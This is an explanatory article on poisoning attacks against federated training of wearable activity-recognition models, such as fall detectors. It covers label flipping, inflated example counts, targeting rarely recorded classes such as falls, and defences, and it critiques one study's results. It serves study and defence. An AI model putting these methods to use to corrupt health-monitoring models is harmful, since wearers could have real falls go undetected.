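# Poisoning attacks on federated learning of wearable AI models

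## How wearable models are trained across many users' devices

Human activity recognition (HAR) means working out what a person is doing, such as walking, sitting or falling, from sensor readings, usually from a phone or smartwatch. Its uses include step counting, fall detection and patient monitoring. Federated learning trains one model on many people's data without gathering the data in one place. Each person's device (a client) trains the model on its own readings and sends only the resulting change in the model's parameters (an update) to a server. The server combines the updates and sends the new model back to the devices. McMahan, Moore and colleagues named the method and introduced its standard algorithm in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016).

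Federated learning suits wearables because movement and heart data are bulky and private, although model updates can still leak some information about users. But the server has no access to the raw data, so it cannot check whether they are genuine. In a poisoning attack, a client corrupts its training data or the updates it sends, which can damage the model that everyone else uses.

### From a wrist reading to a training example

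An accelerometer measures acceleration along three axes, so one reading is three numbers. A single reading is not very informative, because a wrist resting on a desk and one resting on a sofa both register little besides gravity. Human activity recognition (HAR) systems therefore cut the stream of readings into windows of a few seconds and treat each window as one example. In *A Matter of Annotation*, Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven (2023) had eleven people wear an open-source smartwatch for two weeks, converted the signal to 25 readings a second and cut it into two-second windows of 50 readings each.

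Sozinov, Vlassov and Girdzijauskas (2018), in *Human Activity Recognition Using Federated Learning*, used messier data from nine people who had carried phones at the waist and worn watches on both arms. The devices took 50 to 200 readings a second. They resampled everything to about 65 readings a second and divided it into three-second windows that overlapped by half, so each reading normally appears in two examples. They then reduced each window to 32 numbers, or features, by taking the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of eight signals: three accelerometer axes, three gyroscope axes (which measure rotation) and the overall magnitude from each sensor. Deep networks often use the raw window instead.

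Each window also needs a label, the activity the model should learn to recognise in it, which determines the direction of the training update. The simplest model that Sozinov and colleagues tested has 198 parameters: one weight per feature plus a constant for each of six activities. It multiplies the features by each activity's weights and turns the six totals into probabilities. For activity $c$, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights is $(p_c - y_c)\,x$, where $x$ is the window's features, $p_c$ is the probability the model gave activity $c$, and $y_c$ is 1 if $c$ is the label and 0 otherwise. The device moves the weights a small step against this gradient, so the weights for the labelled activity move towards the window's features and the others move away. If a window recorded during a fall is labelled "sitting", the model becomes slightly more likely to classify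 the next fall as sitting.

### Where the labels come from

McMahan and colleagues had keyboards and photo apps in mind, where ordinary use supplies the labels. For a model that predicts the next word, the correct answer is the word the person types next. Ordinary use of a wrist-worn device doesn't supply labels so easily, and it is hard for an outsider to add them later. *Learning under Label Noise through Few-Shot Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2024) points out that a person can label a video by watching it, while wearable signals carry no obvious cues about what the wearer was doing.

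Researchers often label activity data by having participants follow a script, or by filming them and marking the activities afterwards. Outside the laboratory, the wearer has to help. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven describe prompted labelling, in which the device detects an activity and asks the wearer to name it once it stops. The Apple Watch already uses this method. Software can also guess the label without asking anyone. *A Comprehensive Review of Automated Data Annotation Techniques in Human Activity Recognition* (2023) covers rule-based systems and clustering methods that do this, as substitutes for manual labelling, which suffers from human error and disagreement over how to classify activities.

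Even honest users' labels can be incomplete and inaccurate. In the two-week smartwatch study, participants used several labelling methods in parallel. Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven merged all the labels into one reference record and counted what each method had missed. The button on the watch missed 41% of activities in the first week and 49% in the second. A phone app missed more than 40% and then 57%, partly because some participants distrusted it with their data. A diary written in the evening missed only 4% and 8%, but people rounded their start and stop times to the nearest five or ten minutes. With two-second windows, a start time that is off by two minutes puts the wrong label on sixty examples. Participants also disagreed about which activities to label. All of them worked in offices, yet in one day's recordings only two had marked any desk work.

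Professionally made datasets also have labeling problems, though on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Confusion*, Geissler, Nshimyimana and colleagues (2024) ran six leading methods on six popular HAR datasets and found windows in every dataset that no method classified correctly. Some activities overlapped in meaning, some participants fidgeted during long stretches labeled as a single static posture, and transitions between activities were labeled inconsistently. Wrong labels are therefore weak evidence of bad intent, and any system that learns from wearers has to tolerate a fair number of them.

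Some federated designs do not require clients to have labels. *FedStack* (2022) describes a system by Zhao and colleagues in which devices learn only to compress and reconstruct their own signals, while the server does the training that uses labels. A client in that system has no labels to falsify, but it can still corrupt its readings or its update. Most HAR work on poisoning assumes the usual design, in which clients hold the labels.

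### Federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model. Each one makes a few passes over its own examples, adjusting the parameters as it goes, and returns the result. Phones and watches do this when they are charging and on free wi-fi, so McMahan and colleagues expected any one device to join only a handful of rounds a day. The server then combines the results by federated averaging (FedAvg):

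$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

- $t$ is the number of the round, and $w_{t+1}$ is the list of parameters of the new shared model.
- $S_t$ is the set of clients that take part in round $t$.
- $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the list of parameters that client $k$ reaches by starting from the shared model $w_t$ and training on its own data.
- $n_k$ is the number of training examples on client $k$, and $n$ is the total over all clients in $S_t$.

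McMahan and colleagues print the sum over all clients, which comes to the same thing when everyone takes part. One can also write the rule in terms of updates. If $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^{k} - w_t$ is the change that client $k$ made, the new model is the old one plus the weighted mean of the changes:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

Weighting each client by its number of examples, $n_k$, makes sense if everyone is honest, since 400 examples carry more information than 40. But clients report $n_k$ themselves. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* that the server cannot check the number without looking at the private data, so a client can lie. If thirty clients hold equal amounts of data, each has a weight of 1/30, or about 3%. If one of them declares ten times its true count,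 its weight rises to 10/39, or about 26%.

Weighting updates by the amount of data each participant reports can give one participant control, even if the reports are truthful. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (2026) examines a medical dataset in which one of six centres held 53.4% of the training data. A weighted median, one of the robust aggregation rules that researchers have proposed in place of the mean, returned that centre's update and practically ignored the other five. When the centre turned malicious, the rule adopted its entire update. A single watch will rarely hold half of a fleet's data, but the example shows that the risk depends on how much data malicious clients hold as well as how many of them there are.

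A second weakness of the mean is that it sets no limit on the size of an update. *Fake or Compromised?* (2024) notes that one malicious client can wreck the shared model by sending very large values, and that plain averaging was the only rule deployed applications used at the time. Privacy measures can make a malicious client harder to find. McMahan and colleagues observed that a server can average updates without knowing who sent them, and suggested that devices could send them anonymously. The server then can't notice when the same client misbehaves repeatedly.

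### Why wearers differ, and why that shelters attackers

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that clients' data are independent and identically distributed (IID), meaning that every client's data are a random sample from one common pool. Wearable data are non-IID. People differ in build and gait, so two people produce different signals for the same walk. They also carry their devices differently, and one may wear a watch loosely on the left wrist while another keeps a phone in a trouser pocket. Their habits differ too, so someone who never cycles has no cycling examples, and someone who rarely wears the watch has few examples of any activity.

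Peretti, De Luna and colleagues (2026), in *FedAvg for HAR*, measured how much wearers' data differ, using accelerometer data from fifteen people doing eight activities and treating each person as a client. A model trained on one person's data did well on that person, but its accuracy on everyone's data together was between 0.3 and 0.6. On the same test, FedAvg reached 0.81 and a model trained centrally on the pooled data reached 0.89. Fine-tuning the federated model on a client's own data, which is one way to personalise it, raised accuracy for that client but lowered accuracy on the whole group to between 0.55 and 0.7.

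In the same study, Peretti and colleagues removed one activity from each client's data, a different one from client to client, and tested whether the models could recognise the activity that each client had never recorded. The shared model did this better than the fine-tuned ones for all fifteen people. Federation helped here, but it also makes a wearer's protection against a rare event depend on other people's examples. Someone who has never fallen while wearing the watch contributes no examples of falls, and has no data that would reveal whether poisoning had damaged the model's ability to detect them.

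This variety makes it hard for a server to detect attackers. The server can compare the updates and distrust any that lie far from the rest, but *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) explains why distance alone is misleading. An honest client's gradient (the direction in which its data push the model) typically differs from the true one by roughly $\sqrt{d/n_k}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n_k$ is the client's number of examples. By chance alone, a client with 25 examples will therefore tend to stray four times as far as one with 400. This calculation assumes that all clients draw data from the same distribution. If a user has an unusual gait, such as from walking with a stick, more data does not close the gap, because that user's movements really do differ from other people's.

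*Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) says that methods that discard outlying updates are inapplicable when clients' data differ, and *A Survey of Trustworthy Federated Learning* (2023) says that these methods' IID assumption conflicts with real federated systems. These objections may be too strong for human activity recognition. *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human Sensing* (2025) lists a system that sorts clients into clusters and spots malicious ones by their abnormal updates. Comparing wearers with others who move like them is plausibly fairer than comparing them with everyone, though someone who walks with a stick may not fit any cluster.

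Accuracy is no better as a test of whether a client is honest. In *Using Anomaly Detection to Detect Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning Applications*, a study of HAR and the classification of heart rhythms from electrocardiograms (ECGs), Raza, Li and colleagues (2022) note that an honest client's model can score badly because its owner had little data or trained too briefly. Sozinov and colleagues dropped clients whose models fell below a set accuracy on their own test data, but warned that if the server applies the cutoff too early, normal clients will not have had time to reach it.

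### The UCI HAR dataset

Many experiments on poisoned wearable models use one small public dataset, *Human Activity Recognition Using Smartphones* (UCI HAR). According to its UCI Machine Learning Repository page (2012), thirty volunteers aged 19 to 48 wore a Samsung Galaxy S II phone at the waist while walking, walking upstairs, walking downstairs, sitting, standing and lying down. The phone recorded acceleration and rotation 50 times a second. The dataset's makers filtered out noise, separated gravity from body movement, and cut the signals into 2.56-second windows (128 readings) that overlap by half. They computed 561 features from each window and labelled the resulting 10,299 examples by hand from video.

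Every example in the dataset is labelled with the person it came from, so researchers can treat each person as a client and get realistic differences between clients. With image data, they usually have to divide the examples among clients artificially. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) treated each of the thirty people as a client, with 281 to 409 examples per person and a mean of 343. It trained a simple linear classifier and made six of the clients malicious by default.

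The dataset's signals came from a phone worn at the waist, so they differ from those of a watch. Its labels were made from video and are much cleaner than anything a wearer would supply. None of its six activities is a fall, so a study of missed falls has to use another pair of classes as a stand-in. Cao and colleagues tested on held-back windows from the same thirty people whose data trained the model, whereas the dataset's original split reserves 30% of the volunteers for testing. Their reported accuracy is therefore for wearers the model was trained on, and the gap that Peretti and colleagues found between wearers suggests that it would be lower for new ones.

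### What a malicious client can do

A threat model specifies what an attacker knows, wants and can change. For example, a federated fall detector might classify windows of sensor data as falling, sitting, walking or another activity, and call for help when it detects a fall. An attacker might want it to report falls as sitting.

The attacker controls one or more clients. Cao and colleagues consider both fake clients that the attacker adds and genuine devices that the attacker takes over, and they assume the server is not compromised. On a controlled client, the attacker can change the readings, the labels, the reported number of examples, the training procedure and the update, but it cannot change anything on other people's devices. Much of the literature calls such a client Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for a participant that may send anything, through malice or malfunction.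 Faulty data alone can reduce accuracy. When Sozinov and colleagues added nine clients with nonsensical sensor data to nine real ones, accuracy fell from 0.82 to 0.73. That loss is modest given that half the clients had nonsensical data, and a deliberate attacker can be expected to do more damage with fewer clients.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training data, and the client then trains on it normally and sends the resulting update. The simplest form is label flipping, which changes only the labels. For example, the attacker labels sensor readings from a fall as sitting. This may take no technical skill if the label comes from a prompt on the watch and the wearer can tap the wrong answer. In model poisoning, the client alters the update itself before sending it, for instance by reversing its direction or multiplying its size. This doesn't require changing the local data, but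 it does require control of the device's software. Model poisoning is more general because, as Cao and colleagues observe, an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would produce and send that. They also cite evidence that model poisoning is more effective.

Attackers differ in what they know. In a presentation for NIST, the American standards agency, Vassilev treats attackers' knowledge separately from their control over the training data or the model, with levels such as grey-box and black-box. For federated learning, Cao and colleagues distinguish two cases. With partial knowledge, attackers know the general training settings and the data and updates on the clients they control. With full knowledge, they also see every other client's data and updates and know the rule the server uses to combine updates. Few attackers targeting a real fleet of watches would have full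 knowledge, but researchers assume it because a defence that withstands the stronger attacker should also withstand the weaker one. An attack that works only with full knowledge is weaker evidence of a practical threat.

Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack increases errors of every kind. The fall detector would start to confuse walking with lying down and sitting with climbing stairs, and users would probably notice within a day. Raza and colleagues give sabotage of a competitor's system as one possible motive. A targeted attack causes only the errors the attacker has chosen, such as classifying falls as sitting, while everything else works. A backdoor is narrower still, because the model misclassifies a fall only when the signal contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker has chosen.

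Targeted attacks are hard to detect from the metrics developers usually watch. If one window in 500 shows a fall, a detector that misses every fall loses 0.2 percentage points of overall accuracy, which is less than the ordinary variation between training runs. To notice the failure, developers have to measure errors on falls separately, which requires recordings of falls with trustworthy labels.

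## Label flipping when sensor data are collected centrally

The first studies of label flipping on wearable data assumed that people send labelled readings to a server, which trains one model on all of them. Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues (2022), in *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System*, believed theirs was the first such attack on sensor-based human activity recognition. They considered mobile crowdsensing, in which volunteers record data on their own phones and upload them with labels. Laboratory recordings are much safer, but the datasets are small, and two popular ones have only 51 and ten participants. Crowdsensing reaches more people, but any of them can upload a wrong label.

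Label flipping had already been studied on other kinds of data. Shahid and colleagues report that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov studied it in 2011 on support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. Their attacker could change a fixed percentage of the training labels, either at random or to do the most harm. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018) proposed an efficient way of choosing harmful flips, and a defence that gives each example the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Most of this work dealt with two classes, where each example has only one possible wrong label, compared with five when there are six activities.

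### The ideal attack and the one they ran

Shahid and colleagues describe an untargeted attacker who wants to do as much damage as possible without changing so many labels that the operator notices. Suppose the attacker can flip $p$ of the $n$ windows in the training set. The ideal attack takes every possible subset of $p$ windows, tries every combination of wrong labels on it, trains a model on each corrupted dataset and keeps the dataset whose model has the highest loss. With $K$ activities, the number of models to train is

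$$\binom{n}{p}(K-1)^p.$$

For 100 windows, five flips and six activities, that is about 235 billion models. UCI HAR has about a hundred times as many windows, so nobody can run this attack. Shahid and colleagues therefore propose a randomised version:

1. Pick $p$ windows at random.
2. Replace each one's label with a wrong label, also picked at random.
3. Train a model on the result and calculate its loss.
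4. Repeat until the number of attempts reaches a limit, $\beta$, or the loss exceeds a target, $\delta$. Then keep the corrupted dataset that gave the highest loss.

With a large $\beta$ and a high $\delta$, the algorithm searches for damaging flips. In the experiment, however, Shahid and colleagues set $\beta = 1$ and $\delta = 0$ to get results quickly. Any imperfect model has a loss above zero, so the algorithm stops after one attempt and has only one dataset to choose from, which means they tested plain random flipping.

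Random flipping also makes most of their threat model irrelevant. They assume an attacker who knows the data distribution, part of the training set, the training algorithm and the model's settings, which they concede is somewhat unrealistic. Random flipping requires none of that knowledge, and a phone can do it while recording. But the experiment doesn't show how much more damage well-chosen flips would do.

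### Results on UCI HAR

Shahid and colleagues trained four classifiers with default settings on data from 75% of the volunteers and tested them on data from the rest. The classifiers were a multi-layer perceptron (a simple neural network), a decision tree, a random forest and XGBoost. A decision tree classifies a window by a series of yes-or-no questions about its features. A random forest takes a vote among many such trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for each share of flipped training labels.

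| Classifier | Clean | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-layer perceptron | 94 | 93 | 77 | 71 | 39 | 27 | 21 | 19 |
| Decision tree | 86 | 83 | 65 | 63 | 35 | 27 | 21 | 18 |
| Random forest | 92 | 92 | 84 | 80 | 56 | 45 | 35 | 27 |
| XGBoost | 96 | 93 | 83 | 80 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 27 |

Random guessing among six activities would score about 17%. On these figures, a neural network or a decision tree does little better than that when 30% of the windows are mislabelled at random. Mislabelling only 5% lowers the neural network's score by 17 points. A crowdsensed dataset could easily reach 5% without any attacker, judging by the error rates that Hoelzemann and Van Laerhoven found in honest wearers' labels.

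### Relabelling from trusted neighbours

The defence adapts Paudice and colleagues' method. The operator collects a small trusted dataset, for instance by filming volunteers and correcting their labels from the video. When someone uploads a window, the server finds the $K$ most similar trusted windows and replaces the uploaded label with the most common label among them.

Relabelling with nine neighbours brought the neural network's score back to 91% when 20% of labels were flipped, compared with 27% without the defence. When 30% were flipped, the neural network scored 89%, the random forest and XGBoost both scored 88%, and the decision tree scored 82%. Shahid and colleagues tested trusted sets of 5% to 25% of the training data, and the relabelling was more than 90% accurate at every size.

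The test was easy, though. The trusted windows came from the training data, apparently without a split by person, so the trusted set probably included the same volunteers whose labels were then flipped. Because UCI HAR's windows overlap, a window's nearest trusted neighbour may even contain some of the same readings. An operator who builds a trusted set by filming twenty people in a laboratory has no such match for a stranger's uploads, and may well wrongly change the honest labels of someone who walks with a stick.

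The results also seem inconsistent with the procedure as described. It gives every window the label of its trusted neighbours and ignores the uploaded label, so the number of labels the attacker flipped shouldn't matter. Yet the neural network's accuracy after relabelling falls from 94% when 1% of labels are flipped to 89% when 30% are, and the other three classifiers decline too. This would make sense if the experiment relabelled only the windows known to be flipped, but Shahid and colleagues don't describe it that way, and a real server wouldn't know which windows those were.

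Discarding every uploaded label also loses much of the benefit of crowdsensing. The server still gets varied sensor readings, but it can't learn to recognise an activity that is missing from the trusted set.

### Is the drop believable?

Random flips spread the wrong labels thinly. Suppose the attacker flips a share $\rho$ of the labels, choosing evenly among the wrong ones. If $\eta_c(x)$ is the probability that a window with features $x$ really shows activity $c$, then the share of such windows labelled $c$ after the attack is

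$$\tilde{\eta}_c(x) = \frac{\rho}{K-1} + \left(1 - \frac{K\rho}{K-1}\right)\eta_c(x),$$

where $K$ is again the number of activities. For six activities and 30% flips this is $0.06 + 0.64\,\eta_c(x)$. Among windows that clearly show walking, 70% still say "walking" and each of the five wrong labels gets 6%. The true label stays the commonest until the attacker flips five sixths of the data, or 83%. A model that learns the commonest label for each kind of window should therefore barely notice 30%.

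Real models have limited data and can memorise wrong labels, so some drop in score is normal. But with 30% of the labels flipped, Shahid and colleagues' neural network scored 19%, well below what even a model with no resistance to wrong labels should score. Such a model, copying the label of the most similar training window, should still score about 66% if it scores 94% on clean data, because 70% of the labels it copies are unchanged.

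Even carefully placed flips would be unlikely to do that much damage. If a model predicts the majority label in each region of the input space, an attacker has to flip just over half the labels in a region to change the predictions there. Flipping 30% of all labels can therefore change the predictions for at most about 60% of the inputs, leaving roughly 40% correct. Corrupted test labels would not explain the damage either, because a perfect model would still score 70% if Shahid and colleagues had used them.

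Other experiments on motion data found much smaller losses. In the closest comparison, *Similarity Embedding Networks for Robust Human Activity Recognition*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2021) randomly changed training labels for six activities and tested on clean ones. On USC-HAD, a dataset recorded at the hip, an ordinary deep network scored 97.3% with clean labels, 95.7% with 10% of them changed and 75.1% with 40% changed. On a messier dataset from several kinds of phone, its score fell from 96% with clean labels to 77.25% with 40% changed. Their USC-HAD training set had only about 2,500 windows, roughly a third as many as Shahid and colleagues had, which should have made the network more fragile. Li and colleagues also proposed a network that assigns each window to the nearest class average, which still scored 91.5% on USC-HAD with 40% of labels changed.

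*Learning under Label Noise through Few-Shot Human-in-the-Loop Refinement* reports a similar pattern for standard training on two wearable-sensing tasks. With 20% of the labels wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 78.9% on one task and from 89.2% to 85.6% on the other. Steep losses began only at 40%. The wrong labels were somewhat more concentrated than uniform flips, which if anything should make them more harmful.

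Labelling errors that arise naturally have much the same effect. Cruciani, Cleland and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Annotation for Human Activity Recognition in Free Living Using a Smartphone*, used step counts and GPS to label data from one researcher's phone automatically, and found that 80–85% of the labels were right. Neural networks and random forests trained on these labels still reached an F-score (a combined measure of missed and false detections) of 84%, while weaker methods reached 64–74%. Data from one person provide little evidence about differences between people, but having 15–20% of the labels wrong clearly did not make the models useless.

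Results from outside activity recognition point the same way:

- In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), flipping 20% of the labels on images of handwritten digits cost a random forest less than one percentage point and logistic regression about seven.
- *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) reports losses of about 10 to 15 points at 35% flips, for groups of three random forests on four datasets.
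- Dubel, Wijata and Nalepa (2023), in *On the Impact of Noisy Labels on Supervised Classification Models*, compared eight kinds of classifier on almost forty two-class datasets. The multi-layer perceptron gave the best predictions overall under random flips, whereas in Shahid and colleagues' table it is one of the two weakest.

*On the Robustness of Decision Tree Learning under Label Noise* (2016) proves that, with enough data, uniform flips don't change the best split at each node of a decision tree, but a few thousand windows may not be enough. The same paper cites a proof by Long and Servedio that a broad family of training losses, including those behind many boosting methods, has no general protection against uniform label noise. XGBoost, a boosting method, was nevertheless one of the two classifiers that held up best. Chance is unlikely to explain such a steady decline in four classifiers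 at once, although Shahid and colleagues give single figures with no spread across repeated runs, and *Enhancing Robustness of On-line Learning Models on Highly Noisy Data* (2021) found that the damage varied a lot with which labels were wrong.

The result on UCI HAR appears to have no published replication or explanation. The cause is uncertain, but an error in the code or an undescribed step in the experiment seems more likely than a special weakness of wearable data. It is reasonable to accept that more wrong labels do more harm, but the claim that randomly flipping 15–20% of labels ruins an activity model needs a second experiment before anyone relies on it.

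### Flips that depend on similarity or context

Random flips are inefficient for an attacker because most of them lose the local vote. The same research group later described more selective flips in *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which is mainly about using language models to find and correct poisoned labels. They distinguish random flips from flips between similar activities, such as sitting and standing or walking and jogging, and argue that the second kind is harder to detect because the wrong label is plausible.

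Flips between similar activities should also do more damage per label. If the attacker changes 30% of "sitting" labels to "standing", 30% of sitting windows carry the same wrong label, compared with 6% when the flips are spread evenly over the other five activities. The wrong label becomes as common as the correct one at 50% flipped instead of 83%. Ambiguous windows require even fewer flips. If 60% of windows of a certain kind are really sitting and 40% standing, flipping one in six of the "sitting" labels makes the two labels equally common. Shahid and colleagues' models confused sitting with standing before any attack, so such windows exist in UCI HAR.

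Shahid, Hasan, Imteaj and Badsha first published the group's context-aware spatiotemporal attack as a poster at the INFOCOM networking conference in 2024, which is listed on the group's project page, *Wearable AI*. In a one-sentence summary, Mithsara and colleagues say the attack uses specific patterns and conditions to decide which labels to alter. The conditions could be a time, a place or an activity. For example, an attacker might relabel walking as sitting only when the wearer is on a staircase at night.

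A label-flipping attack that targets a chosen situation can corrupt every label there while changing few labels overall. If 2% of walking windows come from that situation and the attacker flips all of their labels, 98% of walking labels remain correct, but every walking label from that situation is wrong. An audit of randomly chosen labels would probably find few of the flipped ones.

Flipping labels only in certain situations works only if the model's inputs distinguish those situations from others. Climbing stairs changes the accelerometer signal, so a model could learn to treat it differently. The time of day usually doesn't change the signal, so a model trained only on motion data cannot distinguish a walk at 3 a.m. from the same walk at noon. It pools the two, and the flipped labels become a harmless 2% of noise. Attacks tied to time or place are a serious threat mainly to models that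 take the clock or location as input, or where people move differently at those times and places.

### What depends on having all the data in one place

Shahid and colleagues flip labels at random across the whole training set, which covers about 22 people. Flipping 20% makes roughly one in five of each person's windows wrong. The experiment did not test an attacker who controls only a few accounts, which is the more realistic case for both crowdsensing and federated learning. If four or five people mislabelled all their data, about 20% of the labels would still be wrong, but everyone else's would be clean, and the harm would probably fall hardest on wearers who move like the attackers.

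The search for damaging label flips depends even more on central data, because it draws windows from the full dataset and trains a model on the full corrupted version to measure the damage. A federated client can use the shared model to estimate which flips would be damaging, but it can't test them in a complete training run because it has only its own windows.

The relabelling defence does not transfer directly to federated learning, because the server must see each window of sensor data to compare it with trusted ones. A federated server could send the trusted windows to the clients and have them do the relabelling, but a malicious client would skip that step.

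Of the four models in the experiment, only the multi-layer perceptron fits the standard federated method, FedAvg. FedAvg averages parameters position by position, and decision trees with different splits have no matching parameters to average. Random label flipping works in federated learning without any change.

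## Label flipping by clients in federated training

A federated client can flip labels just as a crowdsensing volunteer can, but a mislabelled window affects the shared model only through the client's update. In the crowdsensing system that Shahid and colleagues attacked, such a window stays in the central dataset until someone deletes it.

Averaging dilutes the attack, because a client with 1% of the training data gets 1% of the weight. But each time the server selects a malicious client, that client trains the latest shared model on wrong labels again, and the attacker can change the labels or pause between selections. The operator can't delete the bad data afterwards because it doesn't hold them, and the shared model already includes the resulting updates.

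### How averaging dilutes a wrong label

Suppose a logistic regression model distinguishes walking ($y = 1$) from sitting ($y = 0$). The gradient for one window has the same form as before, $(p - y)\,x$, where $p$ is now the probability the model assigns to walking. If all the weights start at zero, $p$ is ½ for every window, so flipping the label of a walking window changes its gradient from $-\tfrac{1}{2}x$ to $+\tfrac{1}{2}x$, which reverses its direction but leaves its length unchanged.

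Now suppose that all clients have similar data, and call the average gradient of an honest client $g$. A client that flips every label has the gradient $-g$. If 20% of equally sized clients do this, the server's average is

$$0.8\,g + 0.2\,(-g) = 0.6\,g.$$

If 20% of clients flip their labels, the model still moves in the right direction, but only 60% as far. The loss is 40% because each malicious client withholds its own contribution and also cancels an honest one. The direction reverses only if more than half the clients flip their labels. A server that looks for unusually large updates would not detect this attack. *AntiFLipper* (2025), which proposes a defence against label flipping, also notes that flipped updates can be of ordinary size.

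After the first step $p$ is no longer ½, and the balance shifts. For windows that clearly show walking, the average gradient is

$$0.8\,(p - 1)\,x + 0.2\,p\,x = (p - 0.8)\,x,$$

which is zero when $p = 0.8$. At that point a correctly labelled window has a gradient of length 0.2 times that of $x$, and a flipped one has a gradient of length 0.8 times that of $x$. One malicious client now offsets four honest ones. Honest clients pull less and less as the model improves, because it already agrees with their labels, while the malicious clients pull harder.

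The model therefore ends up 80% confident that a walking window shows walking, when it should be nearly certain. It still gives the right answer. Central training on data with 20% of the labels flipped would end in the same place, because with one local training step per round FedAvg performs the same calculation as training on the pooled data. (With several local steps the match is only approximate.)

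In this ideal case, the harm depends only on the total share of wrong labels, so 20% of clients flipping half their labels would do as much harm as 10% flipping all of them. Bhatnagar, Chattanathan and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of Federated Learning Models Subject to Label-Flipping Adversarial Attack*, separately varied the share of clients flipping labels and the share of labels each one flipped, both from 10% to 100%, with seven kinds of model and either 10 or 100 clients. They found that the models differed in how well they withstood increases in each share, so real training departs from the ideal case.

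### Classes that few people have recorded

Honest clients dilute flipped labels only if they have data from the same class. For example, among 1,000 watches, only five honest wearers might have recorded falls, with 20 fall windows each. An attacker who also has 20 fall windows and labels them all "sitting" would be 0.1% of the clients but would supply 20 of the 120 fall windows, or one sixth. The other 994 clients have no fall data, so they can't dilute the wrong labels.

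Because only one sixth of the fall labels are wrong, a well-trained model would still classify a clear fall correctly, with about 83% confidence by the calculation above. But a detector that alerts for help only above 90% confidence would not send an alert. Five such attackers would make the wrong labels as common as the right ones, and so would a single attacker that copied its own fall windows until it had 100.

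Random selection makes the attack's effect vary from round to round. If the server picks 30 of the 1,000 watches for each round, none of the five honest wearers with falls takes part in about 86% of the rounds that include the attacker. Every fall in the training data for those rounds has the wrong label. Later rounds that include honest wearers with falls repair the damage, but until then the model is worse at detecting falls.

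Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) tested a similar situation in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, using handwritten digits instead of falls. They gave each of ten honest clients images of a different digit, so only one client had any 1s, and then added malicious clients that labelled 1s as 7s.

| Malicious clients | Accuracy on 1s | 1s classified as 7s | Accuracy on other digits |
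|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 0.0% | 90.2% |
| 1 | 60.7% | 35.9% | 89.4% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 96.2% | 88.8% |

In a digit-classification experiment, one malicious client made the wrong label for 1s as common as the correct one, and the model misclassified about a third of them. A second malicious client gave the wrong label a two-to-one majority, and the model could no longer recognize 1s. Accuracy on the other digits hardly changed. Fung and colleagues conclude that an attacker must have more influence on the chosen class than all the honest clients combined, which is easiest when the class is rare.

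In the more recent *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained a classifier of hand-drawn sketches on ten clients with different mixes of classes. Two of their tests suggest that the malicious clients' share of the attacked class can matter more than their number. Flipping labels had no effect when five clients were malicious but held only 21.4% of the drawings in the attacked class. When only three clients were malicious but held 64.3% of the class, the model gave the attacker's label to 12.6% of the drawings in that class.

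That success rate is low for an attacker with nearly two thirds of the labels, probably because the model was already 97.5% accurate when federated training began and the clients adjusted only its last layer for 50 rounds. A wearable company that trains its model centrally and uses federated learning only for later adjustments would probably get some of the same protection.

Unequal amounts of data can also give a few clients a large share of the weight in training. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (2026), the two clients with the most data, and so the most weight, flipped their labels. The model was scored on how well it ranked patients by risk, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.874 without an attack. With the attack, the final scores were 0.810, 0.219 and 0.204, and the two low scores mean that the ranking was nearly reversed.

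No published experiment on wearables seems to have tested a class that only a few users have recorded. UCI HAR would need to be modified for such a test because all thirty of its volunteers performed all six activities.

### Ways of choosing the wrong labels

Studies of federated label flipping use several rules for choosing the new label, and often call all of them "label flipping". The table compares these rules for a dataset with six equally common activities, where malicious clients hold 20% of the data.

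| Rule | What a malicious client does | Share of all labels changed | Most common wrong label in an affected class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Gives every window a random wrong label | 20% | 4% |
| Class swap | Exchanges two labels, such as sitting and standing | 6.7% | 20% |
| Source to target | Changes one label to another, such as falling to sitting | 3.3% | 20% |
| Fixed map | Changes label $l$ to $M - l - 1$ | 20% | 20% |
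| All to one | Gives every window the same label | 16.7% | 20% |

The fixed map changes each label $y$ to $M - 1 - y$, where $M$ is the number of classes, numbered from 0 to $M - 1$. With six classes, it swaps 0 with 5, 1 with 4, and 2 with 3. Which activities are swapped therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which the classes are listed. In UCI HAR's usual order, walking is swapped with lying down, walking upstairs with standing, and walking downstairs with sitting.

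When attackers hold 20% of the examples in every class, none of these rules gives the wrong label a majority. A source-to-target flip affects its chosen class as much as the fixed map does, but does not relabel the other classes.

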